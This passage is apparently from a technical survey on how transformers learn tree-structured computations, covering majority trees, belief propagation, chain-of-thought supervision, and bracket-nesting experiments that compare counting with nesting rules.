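Training on intermediate steps can also produce a model that answers directly. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves this for a parity tree. The model first learns to write out all the intermediate values. Training then removes the written steps one level of the tree at a time, and the network learns to compute each level in one of its layers instead. Because a tree with *k* relevant bits has only log₂ *k* levels, this training needs few stages.

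*Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer. The written steps are running parities, and the curriculum removes the earliest ones first.

An auxiliary loss may lead to much the same computation as gradually removing written steps. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compared the two methods. In both cases, the attention patterns formed a tree that picked out the right pairs of digits, although the patterns were not identical.

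A curriculum for majority trees could similarly start with the lowest level and add each higher level only after the encoder has learned the one below it. Liu and colleagues trained on all the levels at once. Their depth-6 encoder seems to have failed at the lowest level, so it would be a good candidate for this curriculum.

Labels for every step are often hard to get, as *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) notes. Wies and colleagues left open whether a few labels could give a similar advantage. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a partly encouraging answer for computations that update a state *T* times with the same unknown rule. A learner that labels every step needs a number of labels that grows at least in proportion to *T*.

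The algorithm instead chooses which states to get labels for. It splits long computations into short ones, learns those accurately and joins them, and the number of labels it needs grows more slowly than any fixed power of *T*. This works because every stretch of the computation follows the same rule. A majority tree also repeats one rule at every node, so a similar reduction in labels seems possible, but the proof covers only chains.

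More step labels don't always help at first. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a small attention model that learns to imitate single steps of gradient descent on regression problems and is then run for more steps than it saw in training. With enough labelled steps, the model reproduced gradient descent exactly. But when each regression problem had few data points, adding labelled steps made long runs worse before it made them stable. This risk is greatest for models that feed their own output back many times, because each pass can magnify earlier errors, whereas the majority-tree encoders make only one pass through four layers.

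### When a loss at every step backfires

Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, found that supervising every step made a model worse at determining whether a directed path leads from one node of a graph to another. The model applies the same transformer layer at each step, and a mask lets each node attend only to itself and its neighbours, so information can travel at most one edge, or hop, per step. After one step, the model doesn't have enough information to determine whether a path of 12 hops exists, so an answer based only on that information would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

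Chen trained the model on paths of one to five hops and tested it on longer ones. One version received a loss only after the last step. Others also received a loss at every step, which compared the model's current answer with the correct final answer. The results are averages over five runs:

| Weight on the loss at every step | 12 hops, after one step (%) | 10 hops, with enough steps (%) | Training accuracy, averaged over steps (%) |
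|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 84 | 87.6 |
| 0.1 | 69.4 | 50 | 94.1 |
| 1 | 65.4 | 51 | 96.9 |

When trained with a loss at every step, the model was right 65 to 70 per cent of the time before the necessary information could have arrived. Chen infers that it was using statistical clues, such as how many edges the graph has or how many leave the starting node. These clues improved its training accuracy, but the model no longer solved 10-hop paths, however many steps it had. Widening the network helped the version with only a final loss, but not the one with full weight on every step. At the smallest width, no version got past eight hops, so the harm from the loss at every step appeared only in networks large enough to do better.

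This is consistent with the majority-tree result because the two losses use different kinds of labels. Chen's loss trains the model to predict the final answer at a point where it can only guess. Liu and colleagues' auxiliary loss trains it to predict each subtree's own value, which the leaves below the marker determine completely. The equivalent of Chen's loss on a majority tree would be to train the model to predict the root's value after every layer. An encoder can do little better than count after the first layer, so this loss would directly reward counting. Chen didn't test the graph equivalent of subtree labels, which would be to train the model to predict at step *t* which nodes are within *t* hops of the start.

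*Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes training with labels of this second kind. In its example, Ben passes to Max, Max to Eve, and Eve to Kai, and the question is who comes three places after Ben. The model repeats a block of layers, and the loss compares its state with Max after the first repetition, Eve after the second and Kai after the third. Later training removes the labels for Max and Eve to test whether the model keeps working step by step.

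*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) reports a small experiment in which every repetition had the same target. The similarity between the model's internal vectors after the first and last repetitions rose from 0.47 to 0.82, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. This suggests that the model was no longer using the repetitions as separate steps of a computation.

Still, repeating the final target can sometimes help. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) reports that this improved training on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles about abstract rules. Its model applies several layers before each loss and then continues from the resulting state, so it has time to compute something before it must answer, and later rounds can improve on earlier attempts. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) recommends choosing where to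 apply the loss based on how the model will use its intermediate states. If only the last answer matters, a loss at the end may be enough.

### Written steps on nested arithmetic

ListOps, a task of nested list operations, shows the same contrast between visible structure and supervised steps. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) describes small GPT-style models trained on expressions built from operations such as maximum, median and addition modulo 10. The brackets and operators in the input show the grouping. When the models had to answer directly, even those with more than 10 million parameters failed on expressions with at most three levels of nesting and three numbers per operation.

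The researchers then trained the models to write out their work, solving the innermost operation at each step. For example, to add 1, 2 and the sum of 3 and 4, the model first replaces the inner sum with 7. It then adds 1, 2 and 7 to get 10, which is 0 modulo 10. Much smaller models learned the tasks with these steps. The difference was largest for addition, which the models could not learn without them.

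The largest effect is on addition, which is surprising because an expression that contains only additions modulo 10 has the same answer however we bracket or shuffle its numbers. Ignoring the tree therefore can't explain why the models failed at addition. Like parity, a sum modulo 10 changes whenever a single input changes, and written steps reduce it to sums of two or three numbers. Subtree labels can help in the same way on tasks where the order of the inputs doesn't matter, so an improvement from them isn't by itself evidence that a model had been ignoring structure.

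Written steps also give a model more help than subtree labels do, because they provide more computation at test time as well as more feedback in training. A model that writes its steps can read each result back before computing the next. The majority-tree encoders had subtree labels only during training, and at test time they had to compute every level in a single pass.

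## When does an encoder recover the tree from root labels alone?

An encoder can learn a tree without labels on its subtrees. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) trained encoders on root labels only, and with enough examples they predicted the root perfectly. The trees had four levels, and the encoders had four layers of width 128, like the encoders Liu and colleagues trained on majority trees. But the experiments differ in several ways, and nobody has worked out which difference matters.

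### Trees grown from the root

Garnier-Brun and colleagues build each tree from the top down, starting with a root drawn from four symbols. The root produces a left and a right child, each child produces two more, and after four rounds there are 16 leaves. The encoder receives only the leaves and must predict the root.

A table gives the probability that each symbol produces each pair of children. Each symbol can produce four of the 16 ordered pairs, with unequal probabilities that the researchers draw at random once and use at every node. No two symbols share a pair, so each pair of siblings reveals its parent. Anyone who knows the table can work back from the leaves to the root without error.

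We can build majority trees the same way, starting with a root chosen by a fair coin flip. Each 1 produces 111, 110, 101 or 011 with equal probability, each 0 produces one of the other four triples with equal probability, and this repeats down to the leaves. The leaves are then independent fair coin flips, as in Liu and colleagues' data. In both tasks, each symbol has four ways to produce its children, every string of leaves is possible, and every string has exactly one root.

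The researchers also simplified their trees by "filtering" them at a chosen level *k*. At *k* = 0 the tree is complete. At *k* = 4 the root produces all 16 leaves directly, and the leaves are independent of each other given the root. In between, the root produces the 2^*k* nodes at level *k* independently, and each grows an ordinary subtree. At *k* = 2, for example, there are four subtrees of four leaves each, connected only through the root.

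Each node at level *k* has the same relation to the root as in the full tree, so filtering removes only the correlations between different subtrees. In filtered trees the leaves no longer determine the root with certainty, so even the best method makes some errors.

### Belief propagation

Belief propagation is the exact method for working out unknown symbols in such a tree. Each node passes a message to its parent, listing how strongly the leaves below it support each possible symbol. For a parent *a*, the message is proportional to

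the sum over all pairs (*b*, *c*) of *M*(*a* → *bc*) × left(*b*) × right(*c*),

where *M* is the table of probabilities and "left" and "right" are the messages from the two children.

For example, suppose the left leaf is C and the right leaf is hidden. Suppose also that A produces a pair beginning with C 30 per cent of the time, B 10 per cent, C never and D 20 per cent. The message to the parent is 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0.2, or 50, 17, 0 and 33 per cent after rescaling. If the right leaf turns out to be C, and only A can produce CC, the message becomes 100 per cent for A. One upward pass of these messages is enough to find the root. Filling in a hidden leaf also requires a downward pass.

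Each level of filtering has its own version of the method, which we call BP₀ to BP₄. BP₄ is naive Bayes, which treats every leaf as separate evidence about the root and multiplies the probabilities.

On a majority tree, naive Bayes is the same as counting the ones. Each leaf of the nine-leaf tree matches the root 62.5 per cent of the time, so each 1 multiplies the odds that the root is 1 by 5/3, and each 0 divides them by 5/3. Four ones and five zeros give odds of 3 to 5, however the ones are grouped. The versions between BP₀ and BP₄ evaluate the lower levels of a majority tree exactly and then count the ones among the results.

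### What the encoders learned from root labels

Garnier-Brun and colleagues' main training curves show an encoder trained on 131,072 labelled examples. After about ten passes through these examples, it reached perfect accuracy on new trees. Memorising the examples could not have produced this result, because there are more than four billion possible leaf strings. The researchers repeated the experiment with other random tables and found the same pattern, although some tables were harder to learn.

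They then tested encoders on data filtered at a different level from the training data. An encoder trained on trees filtered at level 2, for example, scored the same on full trees as BP₂ does, even though BP₂ is not the best method for full trees. The match also held for encoders trained on full trees and tested on filtered ones. This is better evidence than a high score on the training distribution, because unrelated methods are unlikely to lose the same amount of accuracy when the data change.

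The researchers also found that the encoder and belief propagation gave closely matching probabilities to each root symbol, even on strings of random symbols. This agreement adds little for full trees, because the correct probability is always 0 or 1, but it is more impressive for filtered trees. A filtered tree's leaves might support a symbol with a probability of only 70 per cent, yet the training label names just one symbol, so the encoder had to learn the correct probabilities without ever being given them.

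The order in which the encoders learned is the most useful evidence for explaining the results on majority trees. Early in training on full trees, an encoder's predictions were closest to BP₄, which uses only the separate correlations between leaves and root. Later they were closest to versions that include more and more of the tree, and finally to BP₀. Tests on filtered trees confirmed this order. Accuracy first rose at every level of filtering, then fell on the most heavily filtered trees as the encoder came to rely on correlations that those trees lack.

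So these encoders started with a method that, on a majority tree, amounts to counting, and then moved beyond it. An encoder that followed the same course on a depth-4 majority tree would rise in accuracy from 75.0 per cent to 80.5, then 89.5 and finally 100. Liu and colleagues' encoder stopped at 75.8. The successful encoders seem to have had the same early preference for simple rules, so that preference can't fully explain counting.

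### How much data does the grouping require?

In 2024, Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues introduced a closely related model, the random hierarchy model, which provides a formula for how many examples are needed. Garnier-Brun and colleagues don't have one for their encoders. The random hierarchy model also grows trees from the root, but each level has its own randomly chosen rules. Each of *v* symbols has *m* equally likely rules for producing its children, and no two symbols can produce the same children.

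The theory explains how a learner could find the groups from root labels. All the groups of children that a symbol can produce correlate with the root label in the same way. A learner can therefore measure how each group of neighbouring leaves correlates with the root label, cluster the groups with the same correlations, treat each cluster as a symbol one level up, and repeat the procedure. On a majority tree, 111, 110, 101 and 011 would end up in one cluster because they all make a root of 1 equally likely, whereas a counting rule gives 111 more weight than 110.

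The learner needs enough examples to distinguish the weakest of these correlations from noise. Each level of the tree divides the correlations by √*m*, and the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so each level multiplies that number by *m*. For a tree with *L* levels and a fixed number of children per node, the number of examples needed is therefore proportional to *v* × *m*^*L*. Rules chosen specifically to remove these correlations make learning practically impossible for large inputs.

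Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, extended the theory to trees whose shape varies. Each node has two or three children with equal probability, so two neighbouring leaves can be siblings in one input and belong to different groups in the next. The clustering method still works for large vocabularies, provided the grammar uses less than about three eighths of the possible groups of children. Above that, a string of leaves often fits several roots. The number of examples needed is proportional to

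*v* × *m*₃ × *m*₂^(*L* − 1) × 8^(*L* − 1),

where *m*₂ and *m*₃ are the numbers of two-child and three-child rules for each symbol.

Parley and colleagues tested this on encoder-only transformers with root labels, using trees of two and three levels. As the vocabulary grew from 8 to 20 symbols, the amount of data the transformers needed grew as predicted. They needed more data than a convolutional network, which is designed to combine neighbouring inputs, but only by a roughly constant factor. Each symbol had only one two-child rule, so the transformer test didn't check how the requirement grows with *m*₂.

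For majority trees, *v* is 2 and *m* is 4, so the fixed-shape formula gives 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 examples at depths 3 to 6. The search through triples of leaves needs somewhat more than four times as many examples for each extra level, which is nearly the same growth. The formula leaves out a constant and assumes random rules and a large vocabulary, so we can't use it to determine whether 20,000 examples are enough for an encoder.

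The formula allows a rough comparison. For the trees with 16 leaves it gives 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024, and the 131,072 training examples are 128 times that. For the majority tree, 20,000 examples are 156 times the formula's value at depth 3, and about 39, 10 and 2.4 times its value at depths 4, 5 and 6.

By this measure, the depth-3 encoder had slightly more data relative to the difficulty of its task than an encoder that succeeded, but it still counted. The comparison is approximate because unequal probabilities make some correlations in the 16-leaf trees stronger than the formula assumes. Still, a shortage of data seems a poor explanation at depth 3 and a more plausible one at depths 5 and 6.

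### Which difference matters?

The two experiments differ in at least six ways that could affect whether an encoder learns the tree:

| | Majority trees | 16-leaf trees | Has anyone varied it separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 20,000 | 131,072 in the main curves | Only on the 16-leaf trees |
| Encoder layers / tree levels | 4 / 3 to 6 | 4 / 4 | Only on the 16-leaf trees |
| Number of leaves | 27 to 729 | 16 | No |
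| Vectors that the classifier reads | CLS only | All 16 | No |
| What a leaf value suggests about the root | The same at every position | Depends on position | No |
| Relation between leaves | Independent | Correlated | No |

On the 16-leaf trees, Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that encoders reached perfect accuracy only above a certain number of training examples. Encoders with three layers did nearly as well as those with four, while those with a single layer needed far more data. So in practice, as in theory, an encoder can manage with slightly fewer layers than the tree has levels.

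Input length probably matters little at depth 3, where the tree has 27 leaves, because Parley and colleagues' transformers learned from inputs of up to 27 symbols. Length could matter much more with 729 leaves, because attention is spread over so many leaves at the start of training.

The classifier could be more important. On the 16-leaf trees, it reads the final vectors of all the leaves (2,048 numbers) and has separate weights for each position. It can therefore tell positions apart even if the encoder ignores them, and each leaf's vector gets a training signal directly. The majority-tree classifier reads only the 128 numbers of the CLS vector, so all information about the leaves has to reach it through attention. The same kind of classifier exceeded 99 per cent when Liu and colleagues added subtree labels, so the task is still possible, but reading only the CLS vector may make the groups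 harder to discover from root labels.

Another plausible explanation is that a leaf's position matters from the start of training on the 16-leaf trees. A symbol generally suggests a different parent as a left child than as a right child, so even BP₄, which ignores the groups, depends on each symbol's position. An encoder can therefore benefit from using its positional encodings early on, and it can build on them when it starts to learn the groups. On a majority tree, the best rule that treats leaves separately gives them all the same weight, so position is useless until the encoder starts to learn the groups. A majority tree with some leaves closer to the root than others would help to test this explanation.

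In the 16-leaf trees, some pairs are more common than others, so siblings are correlated and the unlabelled inputs contain some information about the grouping. In a majority tree, the leaves are independent, so only the root labels can reveal the groups. The clustering theory requires only correlations with the root, but nobody knows whether correlations between leaves help an encoder find the groups.

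Differences in model size and training length could also matter. The encoders of Garnier-Brun and colleagues have wider feed-forward steps and about 2.3 million parameters, nearly three times as many as the majority-tree encoders. Ten passes through their data take about 41,000 updates, while the majority-tree runs ended after roughly 4,700 updates without improvement. Training the encoder used for the 16-leaf trees on a depth-3 majority tree, then changing one feature at a time, would separate many of these explanations with little compute.

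### Learning from hidden leaves

Most of the evidence about what happens inside these encoders comes from a different training task. Garnier-Brun and colleagues hid one leaf in each input and trained encoders to predict it from the others, without root labels. This took about 1,000 passes through the data instead of ten and needed more examples.

The attention patterns of these encoders resembled the tree. Early layers mostly combined neighbouring leaves, and later layers combined larger blocks. When the researchers filtered the training data, the largest blocks shrank to match the subtrees that remained. The researchers also used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recover each leaf's ancestors. After each layer, the probes identified ancestors accurately up to the corresponding level of the tree and less accurately above it.

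The evidence from encoders trained on root labels is weaker. Their attention patterns also contain blocks of about the right size, but the layers don't clearly correspond to levels of the tree. Garnier-Brun and colleagues point out that when the classifier reads every position, the encoder can divide the computation in many ways. The main evidence that these encoders compute the tree is that their predictions match those of belief propagation.

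Training an encoder to predict hidden leaves first also greatly reduced the number of root labels it needed later, even when the researchers froze the encoder and trained only a new classifier. This would not help with majority trees, because each leaf there is a fair coin flip independent of the other leaves, so an encoder could learn nothing from predicting hidden ones.

### A shortcut that depends on a fixed shape

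In a four-level tree, belief propagation fills in a hidden leaf by passing messages up four levels and back down. The encoders had only four layers, but Garnier-Brun and colleagues showed that this could be enough. In their construction, the network computes the downward pass during the upward pass, which requires storing 16 extra numbers at each position.

Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026) found a similar shortcut in transformers that predict the next token, described in *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies*. They constructed a transformer that parses sequences from a grammar with two children per node, and its number of layers grows only logarithmically with sequence length. Transformers they trained from scratch were much like the construction in both their predictions and internal activations. Early layers gathered local patterns, and later layers combined them into a compact summary for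 predicting the next token.

The shortcut replaces the whole downward pass with one final block, which requires the tree to have a fixed shape. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* explains that when the shape is fixed, position alone determines which earlier subtrees matter for the next token and where the network has stored their summaries. For a four-level tree, the shortcut takes five steps and the full method takes seven.

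A fixed shape allows this shortcut but does not force a model to use it. The same paper reports on transformers trained on two artificial languages that shared the upper rules of the tree but had different lower rules. The models appeared to use the shortcut when each sentence stayed in one language, but a separate downward pass when each eligible subtree had a 10 per cent chance of switching to the other language. The evidence is that the two languages looked most alike just before the last layer in the first setting and in the middle layers in the second.

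*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) provides the most direct test of varying shapes. The models had to predict the last symbol of sequences from a three-level random hierarchy model. Some models trained only on trees with three children at every node, while others trained on trees with two or three children at each node, which allows 1,872 shapes. Parley tested both groups of models on the shape with three children at every node, which appears only about once in 8,000 sequences in the mixed training data.

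With the fixed shape, a three-layer model reached the best possible prediction. After each layer, a probe could predict the last symbol as well as is possible from knowing that many levels of rules, so there was no separate downward pass. With varying shapes, the middle layers encoded the highest-level symbols, and the second half of the network then gradually improved the prediction. A three-layer model never reached the best possible score here, even with wider vectors and about ten million updates, but a six-layer model did. It is still an open question how many different shapes the training data must contain to produce this change.

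The models trained on varying shapes also learned in long stages. After 262,144 updates, a model still used only the lower two levels of rules, but by about 2.1 million updates it used all three. The task is harder than a depth-3 majority tree in several ways, so these update counts don't apply there. But they show that a transformer can train for a very long time at one level of a tree before it learns the next, which is another reason for longer runs on majority trees.

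The fixed-shape shortcut can't explain why the majority-tree encoders counted, because it gives exact answers and only removes a downward pass that predicting the root doesn't require. If majority trees varied in shape, with markers to show the groups, an encoder could no longer tie the groups to fixed positions, but it could still count, because the leaf sum would still help to predict the root.

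## When counting and nesting both fit the data, which is learned?

On a majority tree, counting gives the wrong answer on many training examples, so a model that counts still has errors to correct. With bracket strings, the training examples can be chosen so that counting and checking the nesting are both right on every one. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers on such strings. Some learned to count and others learned something close to checking the nesting, depending heavily on the number of layers. In later experiments, changing only the mix of training examples shifted which method the models learned.

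### Two rules that agree on the training data

Equal-Count and Nested both use a running balance, which starts at zero and, reading the string from left to right, goes up by one for each opening bracket and down by one for each closing bracket. Equal-Count accepts the string if the final balance is zero. Nested also requires that the balance never fall below zero, which would mean that a closing bracket had no earlier opening bracket to match.

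| String | Running balance | Equal-Count | Nested | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()()) | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | accept | accept | training |
| (())(( | 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 | reject | reject | training |
|)(() | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | accept | reject | test only |

Li and colleagues trained their models on equal numbers of the first two kinds of string and kept the third kind for an out-of-distribution test of 1,000 strings. The third kind is common, since only one in 11 of the 184,756 ways to arrange ten opening and ten closing brackets nests properly.

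Li and colleagues made the test strings by shuffling equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and discarding the few results that nested. This is close to shuffling strings that both rules accept. They count a rejection as correct, so a model that follows Nested scores 100 per cent and one that follows Equal-Count scores 0.

A high score doesn't prove that a model checks the nesting exactly, because other rules also fit all the training data. For example, a model could accept any string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, starts with an opening bracket and ends with a closing one. On strings of 20 brackets, this rule would score 81 per cent on the test without keeping a running balance.

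### The 270 models

The strings have even lengths from 2 to 40. Each model was trained on 200,000 different strings, five times each. The models have one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. Li and colleagues also varied the weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, setting it to 0, 0.001 or 0.01. For each of the 18 combinations they trained 15 models, using five sets of starting weights and three orders of the training data. Every model reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training strings.

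These classifiers use causal attention, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so they are not encoders in the strict sense. They classify the string at an end-of-string token. Causal attention makes the running balance easy to compute, because a position that attends equally to everything up to that point receives the average of the symbols so far, which has the same sign as the balance. In an encoder, every position can attend to the whole string, so the model would first have to use its positional encodings to pick out the earlier symbols. We therefore can't assume that encoders would learn the same rules.

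### Which rule did they learn?

Li and colleagues compared the models' answers on the test strings and found clusters of models that corresponded to Equal-Count, something close to Nested, and a cruder rule based on the first symbol.

| Layers | Models | Accepted every test string | Rejected at least 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

No one-layer model learned Nested. Two-layer models tended towards it, and only 2 per cent rejected fewer than a fifth of the test strings. The three-layer models varied most, and 20 of them scored below 10 per cent. Exact nesting was rare, since only three of the 270 models rejected every test string.

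*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a construction that helps explain why one layer is not enough. In the first layer, each position computes the running balance and produces an error signal if the balance is negative. The second layer adds up the error signals. A one-layer model can compute the final balance, which is all that Equal-Count needs, but it has no second attention step to gather the running balances from each position.

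It is less obvious why a deeper model would learn to check those balances, because Nested adds this check to Equal-Count without changing the label of any training string. But the check helps before the model can count precisely. Among random strings of 20 brackets with unequal counts, 81 per cent have a negative balance somewhere, while properly nested strings never do. A model that rejected only the strings with a negative balance would be right on about 90 per cent of training examples of that length. It could keep this check after it learned to compare the counts.

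The first symbol is an even simpler clue. No properly nested string begins with a closing bracket, but half of the rejected training strings do. On the test strings, eighteen one-layer models accepted those that began with an opening bracket and rejected the others. They scored about 55 per cent because about 55 per cent of the test strings begin with a closing bracket. The same rule would be wrong on a quarter of strings like those used in training, so these models must have used something better there.

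Li and colleagues think the first-symbol rule is left over from early training. Many one-layer models that ended up counting seemed to pass through a similar phase. All 18 models that kept the rule were among the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Every one-layer model trained with weight decay ended with Equal-Count, which suggests that the penalty removed the leftover rule.

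Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards Equal-Count and two-layer models towards Nested. At the strongest setting, all the two-layer models leaned towards Nested. If weight decay favours simple solutions, as researchers often assume, which rule is simpler depends on the network. The number of attention heads had no significant effect.

With all other settings fixed, changing either the starting weights or the order of the examples could also shift a model's test score by more than 90 points, although its accuracy on ordinary strings barely changed. The models that learned Nested often did so long after they had mastered the ordinary strings, as in Murty and colleagues' experiments on English.

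Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal state. All the LSTMs that mastered the training task scored above 60 per cent on the test, so none of them learned Equal-Count. An LSTM can keep the running balance in its state, which may make Nested the easier rule for it to learn.

The two-layer results are evidence against the idea that transformers are always biased toward rules that ignore order. Encoders trained on majority trees kept counting even though it lowered their accuracy, while most of the two-layer models trained on brackets moved away from pure counting even though it fit their training data. But the bracket task is easier because the same running balance works at every position, and causal attention almost provides it. To compute a majority tree, an encoder has to learn which leaves belong together.

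### Attention that tracks the nesting

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether they could predict a model's rule without using the test strings. They looked at how the end token attends to the rest of the string and found heads that separate positions with a negative balance from the others. Violation detectors attend more to the negative positions. Sign-matching heads attend to these positions if the string's final balance is negative, and to the other positions if it isn't. To qualify as either type, a head had to follow the pattern on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

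These heads never appeared in a model's first layer, so one-layer models had none. Of the two-layer and three-layer models that had at least one such head on ordinary strings, 96 per cent rejected more than half of the test strings. Only 68 per cent of the models that rejected more than half had these heads. A model can evidently reach a similar result without them, and the construction in *The Transformer Cookbook* needs only equal attention to all earlier positions.

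The number of layers and the weight decay strongly affect which rule a model learns, so these training settings also help predict the rule. Li and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a model near Nested above one that wasn't, which guessing would do half the time. When the method had already been given models with the same settings, rankings based on the settings alone were correct 95 per cent of the time, and those based on the heads 85 per cent. When one combination of layers and weight decay was new to the method, accuracy fell to 54 per cent with the settings and 73 per cent with the heads.

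The heads predict the rule well, but some of them make the model follow it less closely. To test their role, Li and colleagues forced every head in a model to attend equally to all earlier positions. This lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by an average of only 0.6 points. On the test strings, models with violation detectors became worse at rejecting, as expected if those heads help enforce the rule, but models with sign-matching heads became better at rejecting. Changing one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

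The definition of a sign-matching head suggests an explanation. Every test string has a final balance of zero, so these heads attend to positions where the balance isn't negative. Equal attention makes the end token attend more to the negative positions. Li and colleagues leave open why these heads form. They may be a side effect of learning Nested, or they may help on ordinary strings but cause errors on unfamiliar ones.

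This result depends on which strings we use to classify the heads. The improvement appears for heads that are sign-matching on the test strings. A quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on ordinary strings act as violation detectors on the test strings. When Li and colleagues classified the heads by their behavior on ordinary strings, equal attention tended to lower the test score for both kinds.

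In a related study, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) could read the nesting depth from the activations of models that predict closing brackets, but removing that information hardly affected the models' accuracy.

### Changing the rule by changing the mix of strings

Wang and Murfet (2026) showed in *Patterning* that the choice of training strings affects which rule a model learns, even when both rules fit every string. They replaced some of the rejected training strings with others that both rules also reject, and the proportion of models that learned the counting rule changed greatly.

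They chose the new strings using the local learning coefficient, a measure of how precisely a network's weights have to be set for a solution to work. It is defined using the volume of weights near the trained network's whose loss is at most slightly higher. If halving the permitted increase in loss divides this volume by 2^*λ*, in the limit of very small increases, the coefficient is *λ*. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with *d* weights, *λ* is *d*/2. If many weights can change together without affecting the loss, *λ* is lower. A solution with a low coefficient is simpler in the sense that its weights can be set less precisely.

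Bayesian theory links this slack to the choice between rules. If two solutions fit *n* examples equally well, then to a first approximation the odds favour the one with the lower coefficient by *n*^Δ*λ* to 1, where Δ*λ* is the difference between their coefficients. With 200,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 gives odds of about 450 to 1. The theory describes ideal Bayesian learning rather than gradient descent, and Wang and Murfet say the match between the two is a hypothesis with some support.

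A solution's coefficient also depends on the training data. Wang and Murfet took 30 of Li and colleagues' models and estimated how giving extra weight to each of 1,024 training strings would change each model's coefficient. They then looked for strings that affected the three models closest to Nested differently from the three closest to Equal-Count.

Two types of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings, such as (()))), nest properly except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and were expected to raise the coefficient of Nested. "Almost equal" strings, such as ))()(), have counts of opening and closing brackets that differ by two, and their running balance is below zero for much of the string. Wang and Murfet chose these to raise the coefficient of Equal-Count.

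For each type, they generated new strings and replaced randomly chosen rejected strings in the training set with several copies of each new one. They then trained 100 models on each training set, one for each combination of ten initializations and ten data orders.

| Training set | Rejected strings removed | New strings × copies | Mean accuracy under the Nested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.310 |
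| More "almost nested" | 36,600 | 18,300 × 2 | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | 67,100 | 19,000 × 4 | 0.497 |

(The numbers in the last row don't quite balance, since four copies of 19,000 strings make 76,000.)

As predicted, all 100 models learned Equal-Count with more "almost nested" strings. On 15 of the original models, the new mix raised the coefficient substantially for solutions near Nested but hardly at all for those near Equal-Count.

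The "almost equal" strings also moved the average in the intended direction, but not for the predicted reason. They were meant to make Equal-Count more complex, but the coefficient fell for all the solutions, and most for those near Nested. Wang and Murfet suggest that their theory, which assumes very small changes to the data, may not hold for changes this large.

The structure of the strings may explain this result. An "almost equal" string often has a negative balance at many positions, so a model that checks for negative balances can reject it easily, while a model that counts has to detect a difference of only two. An "almost nested" string has a negative balance only at its last two positions, so it is harder for a model that checks for negative balances.

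The first symbol could also explain the rise from 0.310 to 0.497, even if the model never checks the nesting. Under the paper's recipe, an "almost equal" string must, at every point, have spent at least as many steps below zero as above, so it must begin with a closing bracket. Adding these strings raises the share of rejected training strings that begin this way from half to about 85 per cent. "Almost nested" strings begin with an opening bracket, so adding them lowers the share to about 32 per cent. About 55 per cent of the test strings begin with a closing bracket, so a model could gain many points by rejecting those while ignoring the rest of the order. Separate scores for test strings that begin with an opening bracket would show how much of the rise reflects real nesting.

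Wang and Murfet attribute the larger effect of the "almost nested" strings to their rarity. Among 100,000 random strings, about 500 are of this type and about 3,700 are "almost equal". Wang and Murfet did not compare their method with a simpler way of choosing strings, such as picking hard cases for each rule by hand. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the mix of data can determine which rule is learned than that the local learning coefficient is needed to find the right mix.

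In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a much larger model, a nine-billion-parameter reward model that scores a chatbot's answers and tends to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted ones. Reweighting its training data raised accuracy by 14.2 points on cases where the worse answer was longer or more formatted. Accuracy fell by 14.0 points on cases where the better answer was longer or more formatted, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

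### Questions in English

English questions pose a similar choice. To form a question, a model can move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front (the hierarchical rule) or move the first auxiliary (the linear rule), and both rules fit all the training questions. Murty and colleagues found that long training helps models learn the hierarchical rule. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found that the result also depends on the part of the training data where the model copies a sentence instead of forming a question. The copied sentences can include centre-embedded ones, which have a clause between the subject and its verb, such as "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move". In right-branching sentences, such as "my unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the extra clause comes at the end.

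Qin and colleagues trained a six-layer model from 50 random seeds on each version of the data. Every model was perfect on ordinary questions. Without centre-embedded sentences, none of the 50 learned the hierarchical rule, even when the data included right-branching sentences to copy. When all the copied sentences were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. Replacing 1 per cent of these with right-branching sentences made that outcome much less likely. When 99 per cent of the copied sentences were right-branching, the models consistently learned the linear rule.

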